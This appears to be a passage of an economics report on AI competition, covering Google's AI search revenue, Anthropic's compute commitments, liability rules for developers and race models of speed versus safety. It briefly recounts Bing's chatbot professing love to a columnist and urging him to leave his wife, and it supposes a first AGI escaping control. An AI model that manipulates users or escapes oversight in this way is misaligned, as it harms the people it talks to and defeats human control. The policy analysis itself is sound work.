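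Schindler, however, called exchange rates the largest single reason for the slowdown since the second quarter, according to *Google Admits Its AI Search Makes Less Money Than Regular Search* (Ehsan, 2026). He also mentioned Asian retailers hurt by a change in European import rules, and the end of the advertising boost from the football World Cup. Fortune's *Alphabet’s stock has worst day in over 20 years* (2026) connects the record fall in Alphabet's shares the next day to disappointing growth and to worries about how much the company was spending on AI. The shares had also fallen in 2023, when investors thought Google was falling behind, and this time they fell partly because of what it had spent to catch up.

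Google was trying to make money from AI Mode. In the week of 30 October, Rijo notes, it extended advertising in the product to ten more countries. An incumbent ruled by the replacement effect might have pulled AI Mode back instead. On 30 October one user reported that the AI Mode button had vanished from his search bar, which several websites described as a test, but he could still reach AI Mode on his other machines, and a journalist who looked for the change could not reproduce it.

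### The clicks that websites lost

AI summaries have so far hurt other companies' websites more than Google. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When a Google results page had an AI summary, they clicked on an ordinary result in 8 percent of visits and on a link inside the summary in 1 percent. When the page had no summary, they clicked on an ordinary result in 15 percent of visits. Some of that difference may arise because Google tends to show summaries for questions that a short answer can settle.

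Ahrefs, which sells software for improving websites' search rankings, partly dealt with this problem by comparing the same kinds of search before and after AI Overviews arrived. It estimated in April 2025 that an Overview cut the share of people clicking on the top result by about a third. Google's head of search, Liz Reid, replied that summer that total clicks from Google to websites had stayed roughly stable, but she published no figures that outsiders could check.

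Google charges for clicks on advertisements and earns nothing directly from clicks on ordinary results. Paid clicks rose by 6 percent in 2025. In the third quarter of 2026 they were 8 percent higher than a year earlier, and advertisers paid 4 percent more per click (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*). The count includes advertisements in Gmail, Maps and Google's app store. Google could therefore release a product that took visitors away from publishers without yet losing its own paying traffic. A company that weighs only its own displaced profit will ignore the publishers' loss.

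### What the court made of AI competition

In August 2024 Judge Mehta ruled in *United States v. Google* that the company had illegally maintained its monopoly in search, partly by paying to be the default search engine in browsers and on phones. These payments came to $26.3 billion in 2021. The Justice Department wanted him to ban the payments and make Google sell its Chrome browser. In his remedies ruling on 2 September 2025, he refused to do either.

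Generative AI was an important reason, and Mehta wrote that it had "changed the course of this case". No witness at the first trial, in 2023, had described AI products as a near-term threat to search engines, but the subject was central to the remedy hearings in spring 2025. Mehta did not find that chatbots had already replaced search engines, but he thought AI companies were better placed to compete with Google than any traditional search company had been in decades, except perhaps Microsoft. This made him wary of intervening heavily. Google had an interest in persuading him that its rivals were strong, since that supported a milder remedy.

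Mehta allowed the payments to continue mainly because a ban would hurt the companies that receive them, such as phone makers and browser developers. But he barred Google from making its deals exclusive, for the Gemini app as well as for search, so Google can't pay to keep rival chatbots off people's phones. Google, which also owns part of Anthropic, had already started paying Samsung to install Gemini on its phones. Mehta also ordered Google to share some of its search data with qualified competitors. Nick Turley, ChatGPT's head of product, had testified that OpenAI asked Google for access to its search results in 2024 and that Google refused.

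### Microsoft and Chegg

Microsoft is older than Google and earned even more from software, yet it put a chatbot into Bing in February 2023, before Google had released anything comparable. Microsoft was a challenger in search, where Bing handled only about 3 percent of the world's queries. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, explained to the Financial Times that profit from search was "incremental" for his company, whereas Google had to defend all of its search profit.

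Within days of its launch, Bing's chatbot had professed love to a New York Times columnist and urged him to leave his wife, and Microsoft had to limit the length of conversations. Microsoft, a large company with a valuable reputation, had evidently accepted a risk that Google's executives had declined two months earlier. It gained little, as Bing's share of searches was still only about 4 percent two years later.

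Chegg, an American company that sold students homework help by subscription, lost far more to chatbots than Google has. On 1 May 2023 its chief executive said that ChatGPT was reducing the number of new customers, and the shares lost almost half their value the next day. Revenue fell from $767 million in 2022 to $618 million in 2024, and in 2025 the company laid off most of its staff in two rounds. It also sued Google, claiming that AI Overviews kept students from reaching its website. Premise 2 was true for Chegg, because it lost much more to free chatbots than it could earn from AI. But it could not keep the technology from its customers, and it had not tried to wait, having announced its own tutor, built on OpenAI's GPT-4, two weeks before its shares fell.

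## Why a smaller firm may accept a gamble that a large one refuses

In 2022, Jeff Dean told Google's staff that the company was moving more conservatively than a small start-up because of the risk to its reputation. Premise 4 extends this reasoning to everything a company can lose. A smaller firm that has very little to lose to courts and angry customers may release a model even when the expected harm to society exceeds the expected benefit. Economists had worked out most of this argument by the 1980s, for companies that borrow money and companies that cause accidents.

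### Why shareholders may like risk

A call option lets its holder buy something at a fixed price. If the thing turns out to be worth more than that price, the holder buys it and keeps the difference; otherwise, the holder lets the option lapse. Fischer Black and Myron Scholes pointed out in 1973 that shares in a company with debts work the same way, because limited liability means shareholders don't have to pay the shortfall if the debts exceed the assets. Options are worth more when the outcome is more uncertain, because a wider range of outcomes raises the possible gain without increasing the worst loss.

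Suppose the company in the earlier example, with assets of $100 million and debts of $60 million, can make a bet that leaves it with either $150 million or $30 million, with equal probability. The average is $90 million, so the bet loses $10 million on average. But the shareholders would get either $90 million or nothing, so their average rises from $40 million to $45 million. The lenders' average falls from $60 million to $45 million.

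Michael Jensen and William Meckling analysed this conflict in *Theory of the Firm* (1976) and stressed that lenders anticipate it. A bank can charge more interest or write limits on risky investments into the loan, so the owners bear much of the conflict's cost in advance. People a company might accidentally injure have no contract with it and can't demand anything beforehand.

A company is most tempted to gamble when it is about to fail. In its early years, FedEx had about $5,000 left and could not pay for fuel. Its founder, Frederick Smith, flew to Las Vegas and won $27,000 at blackjack. According to Roger Frock, an early executive, Smith said that without the fuel money the planes couldn't have flown anyway. Economists call this gambling for resurrection. In the 1980s, many American savings and loan associations did it with depositors' money. They were insolvent but still open, and depositors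 had no reason to leave because the government insured the deposits. Some made speculative property loans that would rescue the owners if they paid off. The clean-up cost taxpayers about $124 billion.

Ordinary companies in financial trouble do not reliably gamble. Erik Gilje's *Do Firms Engage in Risk-Shifting?* (2016) found that American oil and gas producers chose safer drilling projects as their debt burden grew, especially when their loan contracts let lenders intervene.

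### Harm that a company cannot pay for

In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) applied similar reasoning to accidents. A person or firm is judgment-proof if it can't fully pay the damages it owes. Such a party tends to take too little care and to engage in dangerous activities too readily, because others bear part of the loss.

For example, a developer could release a model that has an 80% chance of earning it $50 billion and a 20% chance of causing $500 billion of harm to other people. The developer must pay for all the harm it causes, up to the value of its assets.

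| Developer's assets | Expected gain | Expected damages paid | Developer's result | Society's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 40 | 100 | −60 | −60 |
| 200 | 40 | 40 | 0 | −60 |
| 20 | 40 | 4 | +36 | −60 |

The richest developer refuses the gamble because it would have to pay for the whole harm, while the poorest accepts because it can lose only 20. The decision changes when a developer's assets reach 200, where the expected damages equal the expected gain. All three developers could be equally selfish and equally well informed about the danger.

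Suppose the harm is instead 1,000,000 and its probability 0.001. In billions of dollars, that harm is $1,000 trillion, the cost of 100 million deaths valued at $10 million each, which is somewhat less than the figure American regulators use. Society expects to lose about 950. The developer with assets of 2,000 expects to gain about 48, since it earns 50 almost every time and has a one in a thousand chance of losing the 2,000. The developer with assets of 20 expects to gain almost 50. A company would need assets of about $50 trillion, nearly fourteen times what Microsoft is worth, to have a financial reason to refuse.

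Every firm is therefore judgment-proof when it comes to catastrophes, so premise 4 gives no reason to trust a large company more than a small one. This also holds for harms less extreme than the one in the example. David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that the COVID-19 pandemic would cost the United States more than $16 trillion, about as much as the seven companies in this report are worth together.

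For smaller harms, there is good evidence that judgment-proof firms take more risk. Texas oil producers could once escape the cost of cleaning up their wells by going bankrupt. In the early 2000s, the state began requiring them to post a bond or other financial guarantee. Judson Boomhower found in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019) that after the change, small producers did less environmental damage and pumped less oil, and that most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better environmental records.

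A large company can also make itself small for legal purposes by putting a dangerous activity in a separate company. Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins estimated in 1990 that firms' efforts to avoid liability had raised the number of small American corporations by about 20 percent between 1967 and 1980. Judges sometimes make a parent company pay its subsidiary's liabilities, but usually only if the parent has abused the arrangement.

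### Why venture investors want rare, huge wins

Venture investors add a different pressure to gamble, because a small share of their investments produces most of the money they get back. Horsley Bridge, a firm that invests in venture funds, analysed more than 7,000 of the funds' investments from 1985 to 2014. About half returned less than the funds had put in. The 6 percent that returned at least ten times the investment produced about 60 percent of all the money returned.

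A fund that puts 10 into each of twenty start-ups ends up with 240 if they all follow a modest plan that returns 12 each. If they all follow a bold plan instead, each has a 1 in 20 chance of returning 400 and otherwise returns nothing. The fund's expected total is then 400, although there is a 36 percent chance that none succeeds. Its managers will probably favour the bold plan, even though it gives each founder a 95 percent chance of ending up with nothing.

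Amazon's investment in Anthropic is an example of a huge gain. Amazon lent the company money in 2023 and 2024 through notes that it could exchange for shares. Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026) gives exchange prices of about $2.09 and $5.05 a share, depending on the year. At the listing price of $83, those shares were worth about 40 and 16 times what Amazon had paid.

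But a fund that wants huge wins is seeking commercial risk, and most start-ups that fail do so without harming outsiders. The fund pushes its companies toward danger only when the boldest commercial plan is also the most dangerous one. This might happen if the largest profits go to whoever first releases a system that can act without supervision.

### What a rich challenger has to lose

Founders may not restrain their investors, even though they usually have most of their wealth in one company. Robert Hall and Susan Woodward found that founders of American venture-backed companies received several million dollars each on average when they sold or listed the company, but that nearly three-quarters received nothing. People who accept those odds are either unusually comfortable with risk or unusually confident. A founder who already has $10 billion has more reason for caution, since a second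 $10 billion would change her life much less than losing the first. But she can make her finances safer by selling some shares, which weakens this reason for caution.

Customers could be a stronger restraint, at least at Anthropic. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that businesses paying by usage brought in about 80 percent of the company's revenue in the first half of 2026. Many can cut back or leave with little or no notice, so Anthropic could lose a great deal of income within weeks if a model deleted their files or leaked their code. However, these customers are paying for a model that is reliable for them. A bank that uses Claude to check its accounts has little commercial reason to ask whether the same model could help a stranger make a weapon.

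A valuable company also has future profits to protect. Suppose the developer with assets of 20 expects later profits worth another 300, and that a disaster would end the business. It now risks 320, so its expected loss is 64. That exceeds the expected gain of 40, so it refuses the gamble. Michael Keeley found a similar pattern in a 1990 study of American banks. Banks with more market power, and therefore more valuable futures, held more capital against losses and were less likely to default.

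At their latest valuations, Anthropic and OpenAI each have well over 1,000 at risk in the example's units, so they should refuse the first gamble, as Alphabet would. A start-up might accept it, and so might a small developer that builds on a model whose weights are free to download.

Future profits discourage a company from causing harm, but they can't compensate the victims, because they disappear if the business fails. Anthropic also owns little that a court could sell, because other companies own the buildings and most of the computers it uses. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and by the end of June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*).

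The prospect of future profits restrains a company only if waiting would preserve those profits. A firm that expects a rival to take its market has less to lose by gambling.

### Computing commitments as debt

Anthropic does have a lot of cash. At the end of September 2026 it held $95.6 billion in cash and $36.3 billion in short-term investments, and it could borrow another $14.8 billion, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). The net loss of more than $100 billion mentioned earlier did not use up this money. Most of the loss reported for the first half of the year came from revaluing notes that investors could exchange for shares, which counted as a larger debt as the shares rose, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz also reports positive cash flow of $3.9 billion over those months.

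The same analyst put Anthropic's commitments to pay for computing at roughly $800 billion. The company's later filings gave higher totals, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports the 10 November figure of $900.9 billion. About $70.7 billion falls due in the year from October 2026, and $451.6 billion in all before the end of 2030. The payments after that first year average about $117 billion a year until the end of 2030. If Anthropic's revenue stayed at its third-quarter level of $17 billion, it would take in about $68 billion a year. It would need about 70 percent more revenue to cover these bills, before paying its staff. Kahn quotes the company's prospectus: "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly".

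Some of the bills are effectively loans. Broadcom, a chip supplier, holds notes that cover $42 billion of Anthropic's chip rent (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). The 9 percent interest is added to the debt rather than paid in cash as it falls due. At that rate, the debt doubles in about eight years.

Whether such obligations encourage gambling depends on how well the business is doing. Suppose a company owes 900 and is considering a release that has a one in five chance of adding 700 to the value of its business and a four in five chance of subtracting 700. If the business is worth 2,400, the shareholders' stake is worth 1,500 and would fall by 420 on average, so they should refuse. If disappointing sales have cut the value of the business to 800, their stake is worth nothing. They can't lose by gambling, and if the release succeeds their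 stake will be worth 600.

Anthropic is much closer to the first position. Its cash and investments alone covered the next year's payments almost twice over, and in November it raised roughly $100 billion more by selling shares. For now, the commitments probably make it more afraid of a disaster, because a ban or a loss of customers would leave it with the same bills and much less income. If growth stopped for two or three years, those bills would give its shareholders a reason to gamble. Dario Amodei said in December 2025, before Anthropic signed many of these agreements, that the company plans around a low-growth scenario near the 10th percentile. If the company has judged its prospects correctly, demand should fall short of that plan about one time in ten.

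The comparison with debt is not exact. A borrower has usually spent the money already, whereas Anthropic will get computing power in return for its payments and might be able to sell what it doesn't need. It can also cancel any part of its Microsoft contract that Microsoft fails to deliver. Its suppliers, particularly those that own its shares, might accept smaller payments rather than bankrupt such a large customer.

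The commitments would still reduce what the victims of an accident receive. In an American bankruptcy, injured people usually rank alongside unpaid suppliers and behind lenders who hold collateral. If suppliers were owed $300 billion, victims were owed $100 billion, and $132 billion remained, the victims would get about $33 billion, whereas they would be paid in full if the suppliers had no claims.

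### The incumbents that finance challengers

Much of the money behind the leading challengers comes from the incumbents they might displace. The table takes its ownership figures for Anthropic from *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The Microsoft row draws on CentrumXP's *Microsoft wyjawia, ile zarobił na partnerstwie z OpenAI*, a Polish summary of Microsoft's annual report for the year to June 2026. *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (Pritchard, 2026) gave the same percentage for Microsoft in October.

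| Investor and challenger | Stake | Money put in | Value of stake | Computing the challenger has agreed to buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon in Anthropic | 14.6% | About $18 billion | $161 billion | At least $110 billion |
| Google in Anthropic | 13.4% | About $33 billion | $147 billion | At least $121 billion |
| Microsoft in OpenAI | About 27% | $11.9 billion | About $340 billion | $250 billion |

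The values of the stakes in Anthropic are based on its listing price. The value of Microsoft's stake in OpenAI is based on OpenAI's November valuation of $1.25 trillion, and will be too high if newer investors have diluted that stake. Amazon could raise its stake in Anthropic to 23.6 percent by converting the rest of its notes. Microsoft also owns some of Anthropic.

An incumbent earns money from a challenger by renting it computers, by keeping a fee when customers buy the challenger's models through the incumbent's cloud service, and by holding shares in the challenger if they rise. Sales through such cloud services made up about 44 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, about 11 percent of Microsoft's total and more than it made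 from Xbox. Corden (2026), in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*, considers that much dependence on one customer unhealthy.

Limited liability protects companies that own shares as well as people who do. In the first gamble above, the developer with assets of 2,000 refused to launch. But it could put up half the money for a new company with assets of 20. It would then risk only 10 and would expect to gain 18, half of the new company's 36. A firm that is too rich to take a gamble itself can therefore profit from a poorer firm that takes it. The investor need not have any bad intent and may sincerely believe that the new company will be careful.

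A stake in a rival also reduces an incumbent's loss if that rival replaces it. In the earlier pre-emption example, a rival's entry cut the incumbent's profit from 100 to 30 and earned the rival 60. An incumbent that owned 27 percent of the rival would recover about 16 of the 70 it lost. With a launch cost of 40, it would launch its own product only if the chance of entry exceeded 37 percent, compared with 29 percent without a stake. Funding a challenger therefore makes an incumbent slightly more willing to hold back its own product while the challenger goes ahead, so premises 3 and 4 can both be true of the same investment.

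The investors could in principle restrain the companies they fund, and Amazon and Google have reason to, since each would lose more than $140 billion if Anthropic collapsed. But their shares carry no votes. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the holders of this non-voting stock as mainly its strategic business partners. Any influence must therefore come through contracts, and at least one of those rewards growth. Rijo reports that Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets.

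Anthropic also told investors that its cloud suppliers might put their own computing needs first and use what they learn about its business to compete with it. Lina Khan, who opened an inquiry into these deals when she led the Federal Trade Commission, told Axios that the equity stakes create deep conflicts of interest. An incumbent could slow a challenger down by delivering computers late, though it would lose rental income and damage its own investment.

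### Proposals to make developers pay

If companies gamble because they wouldn't have to pay for all the harm a disaster causes, lawmakers could try to make them pay for more of it. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by the law professor Gabriel Weil, sets out the best-known plan, which combines strict liability, punitive damages and compulsory insurance.

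Under the ordinary American rule of negligence, victims must show that a company failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, which already applies to activities such as blasting with explosives, the company pays even if it was careful. Suppose that testing costs 15 and cuts the chance of disaster in the first gamble from 20 percent to 10 percent. If courts regard testing as reasonable care, a company that tests will pay no damages, so it launches and expects to gain 30, although society's expected loss is 20. Under strict liability, a company with assets of 2,000 would bear that loss itself, so it would not launch.

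Strict liability works less well on poorer companies. If a company with assets of 80 had to pay whether or not it tested, testing would save it only 8 in expected damages and gain it 5 from more frequent success. That would be too little to justify the test, so the company would skip it. Under negligence, testing would save it 16 in expected damages, and it would test. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* (MacMinn, 2002) analyses how the two rules' incentives differ when the injurer cannot pay in full.

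Neither rule deters a catastrophe that would bankrupt the company or leave no courts to hear the case. Weil proposes charging for the catastrophe in advance, through punitive damages in smaller cases. Suppose the launch with a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe also has a 10 percent chance of a lesser accident that costs victims 10. The catastrophe's expected harm is 1,000, so adding punitive damages of 10,000 to each lesser accident would make the developer face that cost, if it could pay. The company with assets of 2,000 can't pay 10,000, but it refuses to launch because it now has a 10 percent chance of losing everything, while the company with assets of 20 still launches.

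Weil's method works only if there are smaller accidents that share a cause with the catastrophe and courts can estimate how likely the catastrophe was. Experts' estimates of that probability differ by far more than a factor of ten. The US Constitution may also prohibit such large awards. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of more than nine times the ordinary damages would be acceptable, and the award in the example is a thousand times the ordinary damages. Ten years earlier, however, the court had upheld an award of more than 500 times the actual damages, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much greater harm.

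Compulsory insurance is meant to deal with the company that still launches. If the first gamble were in millions of dollars instead of billions, a developer with $20 million would need $480 million of extra cover. A fair premium would be $96 million, which would turn its expected gain of $36 million into an expected loss of $60 million, the same as society's. The developer would then refuse the gamble unless it could make the model safer. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, Shavell (2005) found that requiring insurance tends to make firms more careful if insurers can observe their level of care, but can make them less careful if insurers can't, because the insurer pays for the resulting harm. Requiring developers to own a minimum amount of assets instead would also shut out poorer firms whose products are worth having.

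Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that insurers would do this job well for AI, because those who insure against hacking have struggled to judge or improve their customers' security. Insurers can also pay only so much. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). American nuclear operators have had to carry insurance since 1957, and their shared scheme now provides roughly $16 billion for one accident. Congress capped the industry's liability at about that level, so the public would bear much of the cost of anything worse.

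Strict liability could also stop launches that are worth making. If the first gamble would bring customers benefits of 200 that the developer could not charge for, the expected gain to society would be 100. A company that pays for all the harm but collects only its own 50 would still refuse. Large firms with assets to lose would then hold back useful AI for a reason unrelated to protecting an older product.

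Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman proposed a more drastic remedy in 1991. They would end limited liability for accidents and make each shareholder pay unpaid damages in proportion to its holding. If Anthropic left $1 trillion of damages unpaid, Amazon would owe $146 billion and Google $134 billion, so both would have a strong reason to ask about safety before investing. Joseph Grundfest objected that the shares would move to investors whom American courts could not reach or who had few assets to seize.

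## Whether the leader or the follower in a race takes more risk

A firm that would refuse a gamble if it had no competitors may accept it because one is close behind. Premise 5, that smaller firms set the pace and the level of risk for everyone, depends on this. Economists and AI researchers have studied the problem with race models, in which competitors can trade safety for a better chance of being first. In most of these models, firms differ in their position in the race, not their size, so a small firm can be in front.

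### How a close rival makes the leader less safe

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents the best-known race model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a given capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise it causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to every other team, while a disaster leaves everyone with 0. For a company, *e* is the fraction of a safe outcome's value that it misses out on by losing the race.

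Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake only by choosing a safety just below *s* − *d*, which is then roughly its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it expects *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking is worthwhile if

*s* − *d* > *s*(1 − *e*), or equivalently *s* > *d*/*e*.

The leader can choose a safety level of *d*/*e*, up to a maximum of 1. If its lead *d* is 0.5 and *e* is 1, its safety is 0.5, and half of such races end in disaster. If *e* is only 0.5, the leader can be completely safe, because the follower would expect a payoff of 0.5 whether it overtook or lost.

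The follower in this model never builds anything. It makes the race dangerous because it is willing to cut its own safety, which forces the leader to do the same to stay ahead. A firm can therefore raise the risk without releasing an AI model, as premise 5 requires, but only if it is close behind the leader.

Armstrong and colleagues also asked how the danger depends on what the teams know. In one case, *e* is 1 and capabilities can differ by up to 2, twice as much as a team can gain by dropping all its precautions. With two teams, their formulas then give no chance of disaster if no team knows any capability, including its own. The chance is 33 percent if each team knows only its own capability and 42 percent if every team knows all of them. With five teams, the figures rise to 60, 67 and 67 percent. Extra teams reduce the danger only in some cases where capability matters a lot and each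 team knows only its own, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that took risks to compensate.

The finding about information depends on the model. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) modelled states racing for a dangerous military technology and found that public information is generally safer than private information. States that learn they are far apart compete less, although those that learn they are close cut safety drastically.

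The original model also assumes that a disaster affects all firms equally, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out. This assumption matters more for the argument about small firms. It is reasonable for human extinction, but in a disaster that courts and companies survive, a rich firm can lose much more than a poor one.

### Why a follower may prefer a long shot

A follower may also gamble on a research project with a more variable outcome, even if it is worse on average. Suppose the leader is 5 points ahead and each firm has time for one more project. The safe project always adds 10 points. The risky project has a 30 percent chance of adding 20 points and otherwise adds nothing, so it adds only 6 on average. If both firms choose the safe project, the follower is sure to lose. If the follower chooses the risky one instead, it wins 30 percent of the time, and it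 doesn't matter how far behind it finishes when the project fails.

The leader may respond by copying. If both firms try the same long shot, and it works for both or for neither, the leader stays 5 points ahead. But if the leader always chose the long shot, the follower could switch to the safe project and win whenever the long shot failed, which is 70 percent of the time. Each firm therefore has to be unpredictable. The leader's best strategy is to choose the safe project 70 percent of the time and the long shot 30 percent of the time. It tries the long shot, which is the inferior project, only because the follower might. The follower's best strategy is to choose the long shot 70 percent of the time, and it then wins 21 percent of races.

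*R&D Competition when firms Choose Variance* (Cabral, 2003) gives conditions under which the leader of an endless race chooses a safe technology and the follower a risky one. In the earlier *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* (Cabral, 2000), the follower picks a less promising line of research because it differs from the leader's, and on average falls further behind as a result. Cabral compares this to a sailing race between two boats, in which the leading boat does best by copying the other's moves. The result holds only if the two lines of research are almost equally good, and he suspects that the strategy is more complicated with three or more competitors.

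When two firms are close together in a race, both may gamble. *Go For Broke or Play it Safe?*, by Cabral and Anderson, finds that patient competitors play safe when they are well ahead and take risks when they are well behind. It also gives a condition under which both take risks while neither is far ahead, so that one of them soon becomes dominant. If the leading AI developers are close together, an incumbent among them may gamble as readily as a challenger.

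These gambles, like the bold plans that venture investors favour, support premise 5 only if the long shot is also the more dangerous project, such as letting an AI system design its successor with little supervision. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment that studied safety directly and linked unsafe choices to falling behind. However, the link came from exploratory analysis, not a preregistered test, and the risks fell on the players themselves, not on others.

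Followers may also have reason to wait. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) studies states that can deploy a risky technology before they have learned how to make it safer. It finds that a follower deploys while still behind only if it is capable and the rivalry is bitter. A weak follower that deployed early would presumably add to a danger it shares without gaining much chance of winning. A start-up with models far worse than the leaders' is in the same position, even if it has little to lose.

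### Dividing a budget between speed and safety

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed brings AGI sooner and raises the firm's chance of being first, but it leaves less for safety and so increases the risk of "doom", a catastrophe that affects every firm.

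They find that if more firms share the same total resources, each firm puts a larger share of its budget into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to bring doom. "The more firms you have, the riskier the race becomes," Dziuda says in an account by UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's school of public policy.

A small example of the same kind helps explain this. Suppose a firm's chance of being first is its share of total spending on speed. If it wins, the chance of doom equals the fraction of its budget it spent on speed. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and nothing to the others, while doom is worth −1 to every firm. With *n* identical firms, each does best to spend the fraction (*n* − 1)/(3*n* − 1) of its budget on speed if the others do the same.

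| Number of firms | Share spent on speed (also the chance of doom) | Expected payoff to each firm | Expected payoff to a firm that quits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 0.20 | 0 |
| 3 | 25% | 0 | −0.20 |
| 5 | 29% | −0.14 | −0.27 |
| 10 | 31% | −0.24 | −0.31 |

A firm's own carelessness causes doom only if that firm wins, and it is less likely to win when it has more rivals. Going from two firms to five therefore cuts the expected harm to a firm from being slightly less careful by 60 percent. The expected reward for being slightly faster falls by only 36 percent, so each firm shifts money from safety to speed.

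With more than three firms in the example, each would be better off if nobody built AGI. But a firm that quits still suffers if another firm causes doom, and gives up its chance of the prize. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find a similar threshold in their model. Below that number of firms, firms expect to gain from AGI, and above it they race even though they expect AGI to make them worse off. According to the Harris account, this may help explain why some heads of AI companies warn about the technology while investing billions in it.

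*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion using the theory of when to make irreversible investments. It describes a "suicide region" in which firms deploy as quickly as possible despite an expected loss. They do so because a firm that comes second has no chance of controlling the AGI, while a firm that deploys hurriedly has some chance, though it may be low.

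The assumption that second place is worth almost nothing was wrong for chatbots, since Google recovered from its late start. It may hold for transformative AI if the first such system lets its owner improve it too fast for anyone else to catch up.

The Chicago model is also relevant to the words "well-financed" in premise 4. In the model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the risk of doom reverses at the critical number of firms. According to the Harris account, more resources may make AGI safer when there are few competitors, because firms can spend more on safety as well as on speed. Heavy venture funding is therefore more worrying in a crowded race than in a race between two firms, and it is not a danger in itself.

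The finding about the number of firms assumes a fixed pool of resources, whereas a new AI company usually brings investors' money with it. Also, as Fudenberg and Koh (2026) note in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the firms in this model decide only once, at the start. None can change its mind about safety after falling behind.

### Why more competitors could also reduce the danger

Polborn, one of the three economists, had earlier reached the opposite conclusion about the number of competitors. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models a race in which each competitor chooses how much to restrict its AI. Looser restrictions make the AI stronger, but beyond some unknown point they cause a catastrophe. The danger depends only on the competitor with the loosest restrictions, whether or not it wins.

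A competitor that is more careful than the boldest one reduces its own chance of winning without making anyone safer. In equilibrium, all competitors therefore choose the same restrictions, and the looseness of those restrictions depends only on the competitor that cares most about winning relative to avoiding a catastrophe. This is the strongest support for premise 5 in any of these models, although the most reckless competitor need not be the smallest.

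Suppose that a catastrophe would be ten times as bad as winning would be good, and that a system 10 percent stronger than a single rival's wins about 95 percent of the time. Polborn's formula then gives a 42 percent chance of catastrophe with two competitors, 32 percent with five and 21 percent with ten. If the stronger system wins only 57 percent of the time, the risk with two competitors falls to about 7 percent. The risk depends mostly on how much a small advantage improves the odds of winning, and it is highest with two competitors.

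How the number of competitors affects risk-taking depends on whether a firm has to win before its carelessness can cause a catastrophe. In the budget example it does, so each new rival reduces the harm a firm can expect from its own carelessness. In Polborn's model, a careless loser can also kill everyone, including its own owners, however many competitors there are. A new rival then mainly makes it less likely that a small advantage will win the contest. The budget example is more realistic if the danger comes from the first AGI escaping control. Polborn's model better fits dangers that any sufficiently capable system could create, such as helping someone make a weapon.

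However, Polborn assumes that every competitor can reach the same strength by loosening its restrictions. In practice, a developer with little computing power could remove every safeguard and still have a weaker model than its rivals, so it would not determine how much risk they take.

### When slowing down alone is profitable

According to UChicago Harris, a firm can sometimes benefit from a credible commitment to slower and safer development, because its competitors should respond by slowing down too. In the two-firm example, suppose one firm commits to spending 12 percent of its budget on speed instead of 20 percent. If its rival stayed at 20 percent, the firm's expected payoff would fall from 0.20 to 0.16. But the rival now does best by cutting its own share to about 17 percent, since it can win more easily and has more to lose by being careless. The first firm's expected payoff is then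 0.22, and the chance of doom falls from 20 percent to about 15 percent.

The rival gains even more, since its expected payoff rises from 0.20 to 0.34. Each firm would therefore prefer the other to make the commitment. The commitment also has to be binding, because once the rival has slowed down, the first firm would do best to speed up again, to about 19 percent. An announcement that a chief executive can reverse is unlikely to have the same effect.

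With five firms, the same commitment lowers the careful firm's expected payoff from −0.14 to −0.17. The other four cut their spending on speed only from 29 to 27 percent. A commitment to 25 percent would help the careful firm, but only negligibly. In this example, slowing down alone is most attractive to a firm with one serious rival, when that rival can check whether the firm keeps its word.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) finds that one laboratory's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds them all, because the others slow down only partly. Gan models a dangerous period that begins when AI can automate the engineering of machine learning and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. When three laboratories race, this period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. Under a common rule that maximises their joint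 payoff, it lasts 69 months and the chance is about 4 percent.

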